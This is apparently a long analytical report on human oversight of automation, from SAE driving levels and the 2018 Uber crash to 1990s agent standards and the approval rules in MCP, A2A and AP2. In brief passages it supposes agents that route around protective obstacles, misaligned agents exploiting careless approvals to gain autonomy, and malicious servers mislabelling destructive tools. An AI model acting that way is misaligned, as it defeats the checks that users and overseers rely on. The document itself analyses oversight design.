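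The main problem at Level 2 is attention, because the driver has to watch a car that nearly always steers correctly. The driver doesn't have to watch at Level 3, but the loss of practice is worse, since the system drives the easy miles and the driver takes over when it has run into trouble.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how badly human supervision can fail. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Once the software recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, partly because Uber relied on the operator to intervene. The operator had spent about a third of the drive looking down at her phone,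 and looked up roughly a second before the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and inadequate measures against complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew in each car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

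J3016 would not have helped anyone recognise this risk. According to SAE International, a system designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 during road tests, even though a test driver has to supervise it throughout. A car like Uber's could therefore be labelled Level 4, which assigns no duties to the person on board, while its safety depended on that person's constant attention.

### The case for abandoning levels

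The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) had already recommended that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy. The board, which advises the US defense secretary, had reviewed many military studies of these levels and concluded that the levels were counterproductive.

A single level of automation can't describe who controls what across a whole vehicle or mission, because a vehicle performs many functions at once and people may delegate some and keep others. For example, a drone can hold its altitude by itself while a person chooses where its camera points, and this division may change for landing.

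The board also objected that programmes had turned levels into roadmaps. Their managers tried to move the machine up the scale, when the better goal was to improve what the machine and its operators could do together. The board thought this produced brittle systems that needed extra staff to cover their gaps. In one of its examples, planners had expected to keep 20 drone patrols in the air, but demand rose to 85, and a single patrol often needed 170 people to support it. This is good evidence of a staffing problem but weak evidence against levels, because the extra demand could explain much of the problem.

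The board also thought that developers had misread Sheridan. He had offered a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine interact at a given moment, but developers had treated it as a scale of technical difficulty.

The board's replacement asks designers to examine a system in three ways:

- by the people who use it, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, and what each of them delegates;
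- by the phase of the mission, since the division of work may change between launch, the main task and the return;
- by five trade-offs, such as following a plan efficiently versus noticing that the plan no longer fits.

For the grocery robot, this would mean asking what the remote operator and the shift manager each decide, whether that changes at a road crossing, and whether anyone would notice that a planned route had closed. These questions are more useful for designing a handover than asking whether the robot is Level 3 or Level 4.

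However, the board's framework doesn't require anyone to be able to intervene. The board still assumed human oversight when it assured commanders that humans supervise all autonomous systems to some degree.

Defenders of levels can reply that a level allocates duties and was never a guide to design. J3016 mostly supports them. SAE International states that Level 4 isn't "better" than Level 3. It also states that a level applies to one feature, so the same car can have Level 1 cruise control and Level 4 parking. Sheridan had also helped answer the objection about multiple functions twelve years before the board raised it. With Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens (2000), he applied levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, making decisions and acting on them.

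The reply goes slightly too far, because SAE lists a "useful framework" for specifications and technical requirements among J3016's purposes, so engineers who design around the levels aren't simply misusing them. Still, the board itself concluded that people had misunderstood the scale, and its framework doesn't sort systems into classes that rules can refer to, which levels do well. The Pentagon needed such classes almost immediately for Directive 3000.09, which it issued four months after the board's report. The framework remained in use for planning, and Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, was still presenting it to industry three years later.

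### From a taxonomy into law

Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute defined most of J3016's levels to help lawyers, in a 2013 report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation. SAE International largely adopted them and added Level 5.

Lawmakers have since written the SAE levels into their own rules. California's rules on autonomous vehicles refer to Levels 3, 4 and 5, and a 2021 US federal order required companies to report certain crashes involving systems at Level 2 or above. The UN regulation on driver assistance, as published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, treats the systems it covers as Level 2. J3016, which defines the levels, imposes no requirements itself, but the level a manufacturer chooses for a car helps determine which requirements apply to it.

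Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal role, the "user-in-charge", instead of using SAE's numbered levels. The user-in-charge is a person in the car who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so. While an authorised feature is driving, this person generally can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives. The immunity ends if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed. SAE's fallback-ready user, by contrast, is a technical role with no legal consequences of its own. The Act also allows journeys with no user-in-charge, for which a licensed company takes on the remaining duties.

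The UN rules now also cover cars without a fallback-ready user. A UNECE forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The regulations rest on a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and on the manufacturer's system for managing safety, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation 157 took seven months from adoption to entry into force, so at a similar pace the new UN regulation would enter into force in early 2027.

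The change affects many regulations because older vehicle rules were written assuming a driver. By June 2026, expert groups had proposed 92 amendments to 88 existing regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They had to settle the roles of users, among other issues, and concluded that delivery robots might need their own vehicle category.

### Levels for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy for software agents, based on the user's role. It describes the same agent at each level, with the same tools and the same request for research on the economic impact of generative AI.

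| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work. The agent helps when asked, or suggests steps for approval. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan, shares out the tasks and can take over the agent's work at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences. The agent leads, and the user may have no direct way to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, resolves problems the agent can't and signs off consequential actions. |
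| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off, but can't otherwise change what it does. |

Feng and colleagues keep J3016's idea of a numbered scale in which each step gives the person less to do. They also treat the level as a design choice, so a very capable agent can still be Level 1 if it acts only when its user tells it to.

But the same level number can mean nearly the opposite for a car and an agent. A Level 3 car must hand over control as soon as its user asks, while a Level 3 agent may have no way to hand it over. The person on call for problems appears at Level 3 in a car and at Level 4 in an agent. Feng and colleagues also define a user as whoever makes the initial request, including another AI agent, so an "approver" could be a program, much like the "control entity" in MIL-STD-882E.

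Takeover time is mostly not a problem for agents, since one that needs a password can usually wait for it. But the agent scale has no equivalent of the minimal risk condition, the safe stop a Level 4 or 5 car makes when it can't continue. A Level 5 agent that gets stuck keeps trying or finds a way around the obstacle, which is worrying if the obstacle was there to protect something. Feng and colleagues doubt that the benefits of Level 5 outweigh the risks in most cases. They also worry that Level 4 users may approve actions without reading them, a problem much like those Bainbridge described, and that misaligned agents may exploit this to gain more autonomy.

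Their largest departure from J3016 is to have an outside body, rather than the developer, assign the level. That body would test an agent and issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which it may operate in a given environment. A new tool or environment would require a renewal. To find an agent's level, testers would first let it attempt a set of tasks alone, then gradually add human involvement until it passed.

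This would improve on a level that nobody can verify, but the proposed test seems to mix autonomy with capability, which Feng and colleagues set out to separate. A weak agent that never consults anyone would fail its tasks alone and so wouldn't be rated Level 5, even though it runs without supervision. Testers could instead record when the agent stops for its user and what it does if the user doesn't answer.

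Other writers have already taken up the scale, but its meaning has shifted. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents it alongside an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues (2023), in which the "consultant" is the AI rather than the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels for companies that build their own agents, but its definition of Level 5 gives the user only the ability to monitor. It omits the off-switch, which was the observer's only control, so a developer who followed that definition could leave it out.

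## Did the first software agent standards include a human?

Engineers began writing standards for software agents almost thirty years before Feng and colleagues graded their autonomy. In the 1990s, companies expected these programs to book flights, compare prices and negotiate with each other, so agents from different makers needed common rules. The rules mostly covered how agents find each other, exchange messages and move between computers. People appear in them mainly as the agent's owner or the person who sets its limits, and rarely as someone who approves its actions.

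### FIPA: every agent must have an owner

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities founded in 1996, wrote the best-known set. In its *Agent Management Specification*, FIPA (2001) describes the platform on which agents run. Besides delivering messages, every platform must provide two services:

- The directory facilitator works like the yellow pages. Agents can advertise their services there and search for others. It doesn't guarantee that the entries are accurate, and it can't control any agent.
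- The agent management system registers every agent on the platform, issues its identifier and controls its life cycle.

The management system can stop an agent in two steps. It first sends the agent a request to quit, which every agent must support but may ignore. If the agent ignores the request, the management system can destroy it, and the agent can't prevent this. Both the agent and the management system can suspend the agent, but only the management system can resume it. This is a sound design for a stop mechanism because it doesn't depend on the agent's own code.

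However, FIPA doesn't connect this mechanism to a person. The management system is software, and it must support five standard requests: register, deregister, modify an entry, search, and describe the platform. A separate list covers the operations it can order the platform to perform, including suspending and terminating agents. Suppose Anna's shopping agent is running on a retailer's platform and starts ordering the wrong things. She can't use a standard message to ask the retailer's management system to destroy it. She could try to deregister the agent, which would end its life cycle on that platform, but FIPA doesn't give owners a right to have that request granted.

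FIPA requires every agent to have at least one owner, such as an organisation or a human user, but the owner's name is optional in the record that the management system keeps for each agent. Judging by the document's change history, this is probably because FIPA made every field in these records optional in August 2000 so that agents could also use the format for searches. The rule for registering an agent makes the identifier compulsory again, but not the owner's name. An agent with a blank owner field would therefore pass a test of the message format, even if nobody could tell who owned it.

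### A message language without permission

FIPA based its messages on speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats utterances as actions such as asking or promising. *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction* (Poslad, 2007) lists 22 message types, including "request", "agree", "refuse" and "inform". In its example, a customer's agent sends a hotel's agent a request to book a suite. FIPA defines each type by what the sender must believe or intend before sending it and by the effect the sender wants. Conformance covers only the sender, so the receiver doesn't have to bring about that effect.

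FIPA's agent communication language lets one agent ask another to do something, but it has no message types for permission ("you may") or prohibition ("you must not"). FIPA's members discussed a logic of obligation and permission in the early 2000s, but it never became part of a standard. Poslad also reports the criticism that the language's definitions ignore authority, so an agent could pass a task to another agent that can do it but isn't allowed to.

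A builder could still assemble an approval step from FIPA's messages. One agent can send "propose" and wait for "accept-proposal" or "reject-proposal", and the builder can nest this exchange inside another when an action needs authorisation. But either a person or a program could send the acceptance, as with the authority codes in JAUS.

Cancelling is also limited. The agent that started a standard request exchange can cancel it, but the exchanges for proposals and subscriptions don't allow this. A cancellation can't undo a step an agent has already completed, so Poslad suggests that designers may have to make individual exchanges reversible.

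### The part about people disappeared

FIPA had planned to cover interaction between people and agents. One of its early lists of candidates for standardisation includes speech, gestures and an "agent programming human interface". In October 1997, it invited proposals on human-agent interaction (FIPA, 1997), and the result became Part 8 of its 1998 specifications.

Part 8 specified two services. A dialogue service translated between agents' messages and the interfaces that people use. A personalisation service kept a model of each user, based on what the user had told it or what it had observed, to help agents predict what the user wanted. Neither service gave the user a way to approve or stop an agent's actions. Personalisation could reduce oversight, since an agent that predicts its user will choose the cheapest flight is less likely to ask.

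Part 8, which covered people, was not included in the final set of standards. FIPA (1998) lists its status as "Obsolete", with "None" under "Superseded by". The 1998 part on agent management is also obsolete, but FIPA's record lists a successor, the specification with the mandatory management system. Part 8 had been obsolete for more than two years when FIPA's request protocol became a full standard in December 2002 (FIPA, 2002).

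The record contains no reason for dropping it. A plausible one is that agents from different companies can work together even if their users' screens don't match. FIPA later returned to the subject. According to Poslad, a working group was preparing extra message types for communication with humans by 2007, but it seems not to have produced a full standard.

### Telescript: limits for agents that nobody is watching

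General Magic, which made software for handheld communicators, built Telescript, a commercial system for mobile agents. An agent could pause on one computer, move to another with its data and carry on from the next instruction. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) explains that every agent had an "authority", the person or organisation it represented. An agent could not hide or falsify its authority.

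An agent also carried a permit, which could allow or withhold particular instructions, such as creating other agents. The system blocked any instruction the permit withheld. The permit could also limit the agent's lifetime, size and amount of computation, and the system destroyed any agent that tried to exceed one of these limits.

The agent's own authority, the computer "place" it was visiting and the wider network region could each assign it a permit, and the agent could do only what all three allowed. If Anna gives her agent an hour, the region allows ten minutes and a shop allows two, the agent has two minutes in the shop. The shop's limit ends when the agent leaves. An agent couldn't get around its own limit by copying itself, because it had to share its allowance with the copies. White's sample shopping agent restricts itself to 90% of its time and computation so that it has enough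 left to get home.

Permits also limited some spending. *More crypto in real life* (1994), a mailing list post, describes an allowance measured in "teleclicks" that protects users from paying for the resources a runaway agent uses. The allowance covered the agent's use of the network but not its purchases. In one of White's scenarios, Mary's agent chooses a romantic comedy at random every Friday, orders it with a pizza and charges both to her Visa card. The sellers check that the agent's authority matches the name on the card, but nobody asks Mary to confirm the order. A faulty agent could order forty pizzas within its time limit without necessarily violating its permit.

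White justifies permits partly on the grounds that agents "typically operate unattended in servers", where their users are less likely to notice misbehaviour. Permits therefore provide oversight in advance. Even this oversight could be incomplete, because White's sample code allows a permit with no limit on lifetime or charges.

Telescript also let users make decisions while an agent was working. In another example, an agent at a theatre box office sends the seating plan back to the user, who picks the seats. The application's developer determined whether the user got such a choice.

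### MASIF: Joe can suspend the search

The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that sets software standards, wrote common rules for travelling agents from different makers. Its *Mobile Agent Facility Specification* (2000), usually known as MASIF, defines an agent as a program that acts autonomously on behalf of a person or organisation. As in Telescript, that person or organisation is the agent's authority, and MASIF requires systems to authenticate it.

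MASIF has standard commands to create, suspend, resume and terminate an agent, and to list all the agents of one authority. OMG standardised them mainly so that one administrator could manage systems from several makers. It assumed that nobody would watch those systems continuously. Agent systems "operate without human supervision", so they must be able to authenticate each other without someone typing a password.

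The specification illustrates all this with a retail chain. Joe, a salesperson in Boston, has a customer who wants twenty blue widgets. His terminal sends out an agent to search other stores, and Joe gets partial results every two minutes. Joe suspends the search while the customer talks to his spouse about colours. Joe then changes the criteria and restarts the search. The agent finds fifty blue widgets in Dallas, and Joe enters the order.

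Joe supervises his agent closely and makes the final decision himself, but MASIF covers only part of this. The standard lets his terminal find the agent, check whether it is running, and suspend, resume or terminate it. The partial results and the new criteria go through the retailer's own interfaces. MASIF doesn't require Joe to approve a purchase, so another retailer could let the agent place orders by itself and still conform to the standard.

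Stopping a travelling agent can also be difficult. Joe's terminal first has to look up which system the agent is on and then send a command to that system. OMG warns that the agent may have moved on by then, because only the agent controls when and where it travels.

The link to a responsible person also weakens as an agent moves between systems. Suppose an agent acting for company A leaves A's system for company B's. B can authenticate A's system and, through it, the agent. If the agent then moves from B to C, it still acts for A but arrives from B's system. MASIF leaves authentication for that second move to future standards because the security technology of the time couldn't handle it. Joe's search stays within one company, but an agent shopping across the open internet would quickly run into this problem.

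### IBM and KAoS: people write the policy

IBM's architecture was for a different kind of software, programs that manage other computer systems. IBM had launched its autonomic computing programme in 2001 because large systems were becoming too complex for people to run by hand. *An Architectural Blueprint for Autonomic Computing*, first published in 2003, describes a control loop with four steps that share a store of knowledge. Suppose an online shop has a policy that pages must load within two seconds:

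1. The software monitors the servers and collects loading times.
2. It analyses them and finds that pages now take four seconds.
3. It plans a change, such as adding two servers.
4. It executes the plan.

The architecture also includes a "manual manager", a person who uses a management console to do the same kinds of tasks as the automated managers. An administrator can automate only part of the loop, for example by letting the software monitor the servers and report problems while people do the rest. If the software stops after the planning step, a person has to approve and carry out the plan.

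IBM saw this kind of approval as a stage on the way to fuller automation. Its blueprint described five levels of maturity. At the third, the system recommends actions and staff approve them, while at the fourth it acts by itself. At the fifth, people mainly set the business policies that direct it. This progression is reasonable for adding servers, where mistakes are usually easy to reverse, but a company that reached the fifth level would no longer have staff approving the system's actions.

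Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed KAoS at Boeing and later at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida. KAoS was a set of software services, not a formal standard, and it added the permissions and prohibitions that FIPA's messages lacked. A KAoS policy can permit, forbid, or require an action. People write policies with a graphical tool and can change them while the agents are running. KAoS checks each new policy for conflicts with existing ones.

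Enforcement happens outside the agent, so a policy can bind agents that are faulty or whose programmers never knew about it. For example, a company could forbid its purchasing agents to spend more than €500 unless a manager has approved the order. This would add a true approval step without rewriting any agent, but it works only if somebody writes the policy and the platform can intercept the purchase.

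The table applies the terms from the grocery robot's road crossing to all five designs.

| Design | What it requires or assumes | What it permits or omits |
|---|---|---|
| FIPA | Requires an owner, who may be an organisation | Permits approval between agents; omits a human supervisor |
| Telescript | Requires an authority; assumes that people set limits beforehand | Permits live choices by the user |
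| MASIF | Requires an authority; assumes platforms run unattended | Permits the user to suspend or end an agent; omits approval |
| IBM's architecture | Assumes that people set policy | Permits approval and manual management |
| KAoS | Assumes that human authorities write policy | Permits a policy that requires approval |

None of the five requires a person to approve an agent's actions. Three require an owner or an authority, which establishes who is responsible for the agent. That is useful after something has gone wrong, but an owner can be a company and doesn't have to watch what the agent does.

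### What did later systems inherit?

A citation, shared staff or reused code would be good evidence that one of these designs influenced another. Similar features alone would be weak evidence, since almost any system of cooperating programs needs names, messages and a way to find services.

Some early links are well documented. OMG credits General Magic and four other companies with submitting or supporting parts of MASIF, which uses Telescript's terms "authority", "place" and "region". Poslad reports that the KAoS toolkit implemented a Java programming interface based on FIPA's abstract architecture.

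FIPA's clearest descendant is JADE, an open-source toolkit for building agents in Java. JADE's documentation covers software for working with the management system and directory that FIPA specified. JADE also gave administrators a graphical console for suspending and killing agents. FIPA had no standard request for killing an agent, so JADE added its own, which other makers' platforms were not required to support.

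The standards had a following for a while. Poslad found 80 projects that reported using FIPA's specifications in a 2003 survey, and nearly 150 separate agent systems joined a shared test network. In tests in 1999 and 2001, JADE and two other toolkits needed only minor changes to the specifications to work together. But by 2007 JADE was the only one of five open-source FIPA toolkits still active. Most developers had also ignored FIPA's formal definitions of messages and relied on informal meanings.

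The engineering association IEEE accepted FIPA as its eleventh standards committee on 8 June 2005, according to FIPA's home page, but this didn't turn FIPA's specifications into IEEE standards. Seven years later, Huget (2012) was still recruiting members in *FIPA wants you!* for the "significant effort" of converting them. The committee approved a new FIPA standard in January 2012, according to the University of Bologna's *History*, but it was a template for documenting how teams design software.

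There seems to be no documented link between these standards and A2A and MCP, two protocols that language model agents use today. MCP's developers say it was inspired by a different protocol, one that connects code editors to programming tools. Engineers who had used JADE could have brought its ideas to A2A or MCP, but showing this would require evidence such as a design note or an interview.

*Back to the Future*, an online essay by spellboundproductions, compares Telescript's permits favourably with the "unchecked API permissions" of current AI agents. This is a reasonable argument for reviving permits, but it is also evidence that current agents did not inherit them from Telescript, because the essay presents permits as something these agents lack.

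## What do today's agent protocols require of the user?

Agents built on large language models need common rules for much the same reasons as the agents of the 1990s did. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect language models to tools such as databases and calendars. Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents give each other work, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets them pay for things. All three provide for a person's approval, but a builder can omit it and still conform to MCP or A2A.

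MCP's wording matters because many developers build on it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of MCP's software development kits at more than 400 million a month, a fourfold increase within the year. The project's release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), gave a figure close to half a billion. Automated build systems download the same kit repeatedly, so these figures show that developers have adopted MCP but not how many people it affects.

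### How a tool call works

An MCP system has three parts. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat program or a code editor, and it coordinates the language model. A server offers tools, and a client inside the host handles the connection to one server. Suppose Anna runs an online shop and has connected her AI assistant to a server for the shop's customer database. A tool call then goes like this:

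1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. Each tool has a name and a definition of the inputs it needs.
2. The host shows the list to the language model.
3. Anna asks for something, and the model picks a tool and fills in the inputs.
4. The client sends the call to the server.
5. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the host passes to the model.

The tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and use them by itself. Anna makes a request in step 3 and has no further role unless the host gives her one. An approval step fits most naturally between steps 3 and 4, when the host has the model's proposed action and the server hasn't yet received anything.

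According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) architecture page, the host is designed to enforce consent requirements and handle the user's authorization decisions. Servers should be "extremely easy to build" and shouldn't be able to read the whole conversation. A server that receives only "delete these records" therefore has no way to check whether the user asked for the deletion.

### SHOULD on one page, "must" on another

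The tools page of the Model Context Protocol recommends that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call. Applications SHOULD also show which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one, and ask the user to confirm operations. Both the first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), and the July 2026 version include these recommendations.

The overview of the Model Context Protocol specification seems stricter. It states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" and that users must consent to and understand all data access and operations.

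However, this "must" is in lower case, and the overview gives the IETF's keywords their defined meanings only when they are capitalized. Under Leiba's clarification, the sentence could still be binding, depending on the context.

That context mostly favours reading the sentence as a recommendation. It appears under the heading "Key Principles", and the maintainers add that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", then say implementers SHOULD build consent into their applications. The tools page also uses SHOULD for the same situation, which would be odd if consent were already compulsory.

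Even a capitalised MUST would leave hosts room for interpretation. "Before invoking any tool" could mean before every call or once before the first. If Anna ticks "always allow" on Monday, she has arguably consented to a deletion on Friday. The tools page's "ability to deny" is just as flexible, since a host could satisfy it with a five-second countdown and a cancel button, which Baum and Laux would call a switch rather than a gate.

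The requirements for servers are stricter than the requirements for clients to involve the user. A server MUST validate tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise its outputs, but a client only SHOULD show the user the inputs before sending a call and ask them to confirm sensitive operations.

One MUST requirement protects the user indirectly. A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and a host could use the label to decide when to ask the user for approval. Clients MUST treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a malicious server could label a tool that deletes data as read-only.

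### Five versions in twenty months

MCP launched without an authorization framework. Its maintainers added one four months later and have since changed several other features that involve the user.

| Version | Main changes for the user |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Recommends that a person can deny tool calls. The overview adds that users "must" approve sampling, in which a server borrows the host's language model. |
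| March 2025 | Adds authorization and labels for read-only or destructive tools. |
| June 2025 | Adds elicitation, in which a server asks the user a question. Clients SHOULD offer ways to decline and cancel. |
| November 2025 | Clients that support elicitation MUST offer ways to decline and cancel. Users can grant permissions in stages. |
| July 2026 | Adds the "input_required" result. Deprecates sampling, roots and logging. |

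The authorization framework in Model Context Protocol (2025) governs access. It builds on OAuth 2.1, part of the family of rules behind the screens where you approve an app's access to your files. If Anna lets her assistant edit the customer database, the server can check that the assistant may delete records, but not whether Anna wants these particular records deleted today. Granting permissions in stages helps a little, since she could start with read access and add the rest when a task needs it. The specification's current authorization page still makes the whole framework OPTIONAL.

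Elicitation is closer to an approval step. The June 2025 text, Model Context Protocol (2025), only recommended that applications provide clear decline and cancel options. By November, Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) required these options and added a second mode for passwords and payments, in which the user enters the details on a web page that the client can't read. Under the current rules, a client MUST show the page's full address and MUST NOT open the page without the user's explicit consent.

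The maintainers therefore strengthened only one of the two safeguards. A client that supports elicitation must let the user refuse to answer a question about deleting records. Letting the user refuse the deletion itself is only a SHOULD, so developers can leave that option out if they have weighed their reasons for doing so.

### Deleting 12,000 accounts, with and without a question

Anna asks her assistant to remove old test accounts from the shop's database. The model writes a search condition that is too broad and matches 12,000 accounts, most of which belong to real customers.

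Without a confirmation, the client sends the call, the server checks for permission to delete, and the accounts disappear. The server returns a result marked "complete", and the assistant tells Anna it has finished. The host ignored a recommendation, but no message broke a rule, so someone who tested only the messages would find nothing wrong.

The host could have shown Anna a confirmation prompt first. It has the tool's name and inputs, so the prompt could have included "delete accounts created before 2025", but not the number 12,000, because only the server can look that up.

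The server can now ask as well, using the "input_required" result. The rules come from Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*:

1. The client sends the call to delete the accounts.
2. The server counts the matches. Instead of deleting anything, it returns "input_required" with a question such as "Delete 12,000 accounts?" It can attach a block of data that records what it was doing.
3. The client shows Anna the question. She can accept, decline or dismiss it, and the client reports these as three different answers.
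4. The client sends the original call again with her answer and an unchanged copy of the attached data.
5. The server checks both and deletes the accounts only if she accepted.

Anna sees the number, realises that her shop never had 12,000 test accounts, and declines.

Someone might tamper with the attached data as it passes through the client. If the data affects what the server does, the server MUST protect it against changes and reject any data that fails the check. The server also SHOULD tie the data to the user, the original request and a short expiry time. These protections stop a faulty client from attaching Anna's "yes" to deleting three files to a request to delete three thousand. They don't by themselves stop a client from using the same approval twice for the same request, so a server that needs single-use approvals has to enforce that separately.

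A server MUST NOT send a question to a client that hasn't declared support for elicitation. If Anna's client hasn't, the server can refuse the deletion, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists an error code for a missing client capability. But the rules don't require the server to refuse, and developers who want their server to work with every client have a reason to let it delete without asking.

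The server also can't identify who answered. The specification defines "accept" as the user's explicit approval, but it lets the client gather information "from the user or other sources", and an "accept" from a script looks the same as one from Anna. The developer guide for the AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, leaves the handling to the application. Its sample code returns mock data as a placeholder, which produces a working reply without asking anyone. Control requests in JAUS had the same gap.

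### Why servers rarely asked before

Servers could already send users questions in 2025, but they had to keep a connection open until the user answered. Large services often run many copies of a server and send each request to whichever is free. While a question was open, either the same copy had to handle that user's requests or the copies had to share a record of the conversation.

The new design puts everything needed to continue into the repeated call, so any copy of the server can handle it. Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase, which hosts databases, said in the July announcement that the earlier design had kept his company from easily supporting elicitation. Supabase now wants its tools to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before acting. His statement is promotional and describes a plan, but the technical reason is convincing. It shows that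 a decision about network connections can determine whether users are asked to confirm an action.

The July version also lets a server send a question only while it is handling a request from the client, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement of the release candidate. This was previously a recommendation. Anna can therefore connect each question to something she or her agent started, which makes unexpected requests easier to recognise as suspicious.

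### The retirement of sampling, roots and logging

The maintainers deprecated roots, sampling and logging in July 2026, so new software shouldn't adopt them. *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) gives low adoption, complexity and good alternatives as the main reasons.

- With roots, a client told a server which folders to work in. Few clients supported this, and servers didn't have to respect the folders anyway. Developers should now pass the folder as a tool input or put it in the server's settings.
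- With sampling, a server asked the host's language model to write or analyse something. Servers should now call a model provider directly.
- With logging, a server sent records of its activity to the client. Developers should now use ordinary error output or OpenTelemetry, a widely used monitoring standard.

Sampling matters most for oversight because it had the strongest language about approval. The November 2025 overview, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), stated that users "must explicitly approve any LLM sampling requests" and should control the prompt and how much of the result the server sees. On the sampling page, Model Context Protocol (2025), the ability to deny a request was again only recommended ("SHOULD").

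Van Gent writes that a correct implementation "requires" human approval, along with logic for choosing a model, security measures and support for tools. He partly blames this complexity for the feature's low adoption. His wording suggests that at least one maintainer took the lower-case "must" seriously, and that requiring approval can add enough complexity to contribute to a feature's failure, though he doesn't separate its effect from that of the other three requirements.

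With sampling, Anna could in principle read, change or refuse the server's prompt. Under the replacement, the server uses its own account and key to send the prompt to a model provider, and MCP has no message to notify her. According to the overview, hosts should still get her consent before they expose her data to a server, so she keeps a decision, but an earlier and broader one.

Van Gent argues that the change improves security overall. Sampling let servers send prompts through the user's own client, where a malicious server could try to manipulate the model or extract private data. Removing that risk is a real benefit. The change also gives up an approval screen that was a good option in principle, but few clients ever built it, so it wasn't protecting many people.

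The features will keep working for at least a year, and the maintainers need a separate proposal to remove any of them. But the current overview has already dropped the principle that users must approve sampling, so sampling will remain in use for a while without the strongest statement about its supervision.

### Agent2Agent can pause for the client

A2A deals with whole jobs instead of single tool calls. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide to version 1.0 describes four basic objects. An agent card describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state. Messages carry information about the task, and an artifact is what the task produces.

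Suppose Anna's assistant asks an airline's agent to move her flight to Thursday, and the only seat the agent finds costs €80 more. The agent can set the task to "input-required" and ask whether to continue. If it needs access to another system, such as Anna's loyalty account, the A2A specification of May 2025 recommends a different state, "auth-required", with a message identifying the missing credentials. The task can resume once the answer or the credentials arrive, because neither state is final. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the final states as completed, failed, cancelled and rejected.

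These states are useful places for an approval step, but they are not approval steps themselves. The missing input might be a seat preference, and credentials show what an agent may access, not what Anna wants it to do. The airline's agent also decides whether to ask about the €80. If it asks, the question goes to the client, which may be another agent that can answer without telling Anna. FIPA's messages for proposing and accepting had the same limitation.

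Delegation also hides actions from the user. An agent doesn't have to reveal its internal plans or tools to the agent that gave it the job. Even if Anna had set her assistant to request approval for every tool call, she would see only one request, to send the job to the airline. The airline's agent could then make thirty tool calls under whatever rules the airline has chosen.

### Agent Payments Protocol: a signature in place of a click

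According to its home page, AP2 responds to older payment systems' assumption that a human is "directly clicking 'buy' on a trusted website". If an agent pays instead, a merchant can't tell whether the customer wanted the purchase, and a bank can't easily decide who should bear the loss if the customer complains.

AP2 replaces the click with a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised. The AP2 specification defines one mandate for what the user is buying and a linked one for the payment. When the user is present, the process has five main steps, according to a summary of version 0.2 by Eco:

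1. The shopping agent prepares both mandates.
2. It passes them to a "Trusted Surface", a screen that no AI agent controls. This shows the user the details and obtains their signature.
3. The provider of the user's payment credentials, such as a digital wallet, verifies the signed payment mandate and releases a credential for the payment.
4. The merchant checks that the purchase matches the one it offered, then starts the payment.
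5. Receipts for the purchase and the payment complete the record, which either side can use in a dispute.

The second step addresses the problem that MCP leaves open. An agent can't just report that the user said yes, because other parties check for a signature, and the agent isn't supposed to control the screen that produces it. The signature doesn't prove that the user read anything, though, and the safeguard works only if the signing key is kept away from the agent.

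The early roadmap in the AP2 documentation began with purchases where the user is present. It also included an extra check that users or merchants could require, so a merchant with doubts about an order could involve the customer again.

Users sign the limits beforehand for purchases made while they are away. The payment company Worldline gives the example of a customer who wants a new model of trainers from a particular shop on the day of its release, if it costs less than €250. The customer signs one mandate with those conditions. When the trainers go on sale, the agent creates the remaining mandates itself and completes the purchase.

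An AP2 mandate is oversight in advance, much like a Telescript permit, but it can limit the purchase itself, and others can check the purchase against it. A careless customer could still sign a mandate for "any shoes, any shop, up to €5,000", and an agent that bought a pair the customer disliked would be within its authority.

### Does oversight belong in the protocol or the application?

The case for leaving oversight to the application is partly practical. The host has the user's request and the model's planned actions, and can detect whether anyone is at the screen, while a protocol handles only messages. A fixed rule would also require the same approval for a weather lookup as for a deletion. If an agent made 300 tool calls an hour and Anna spent five seconds on each, approvals would take 25 minutes of every hour, and she would probably stop reading them long before the end. Some agents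 run overnight, when a required approval would stop the work until morning.

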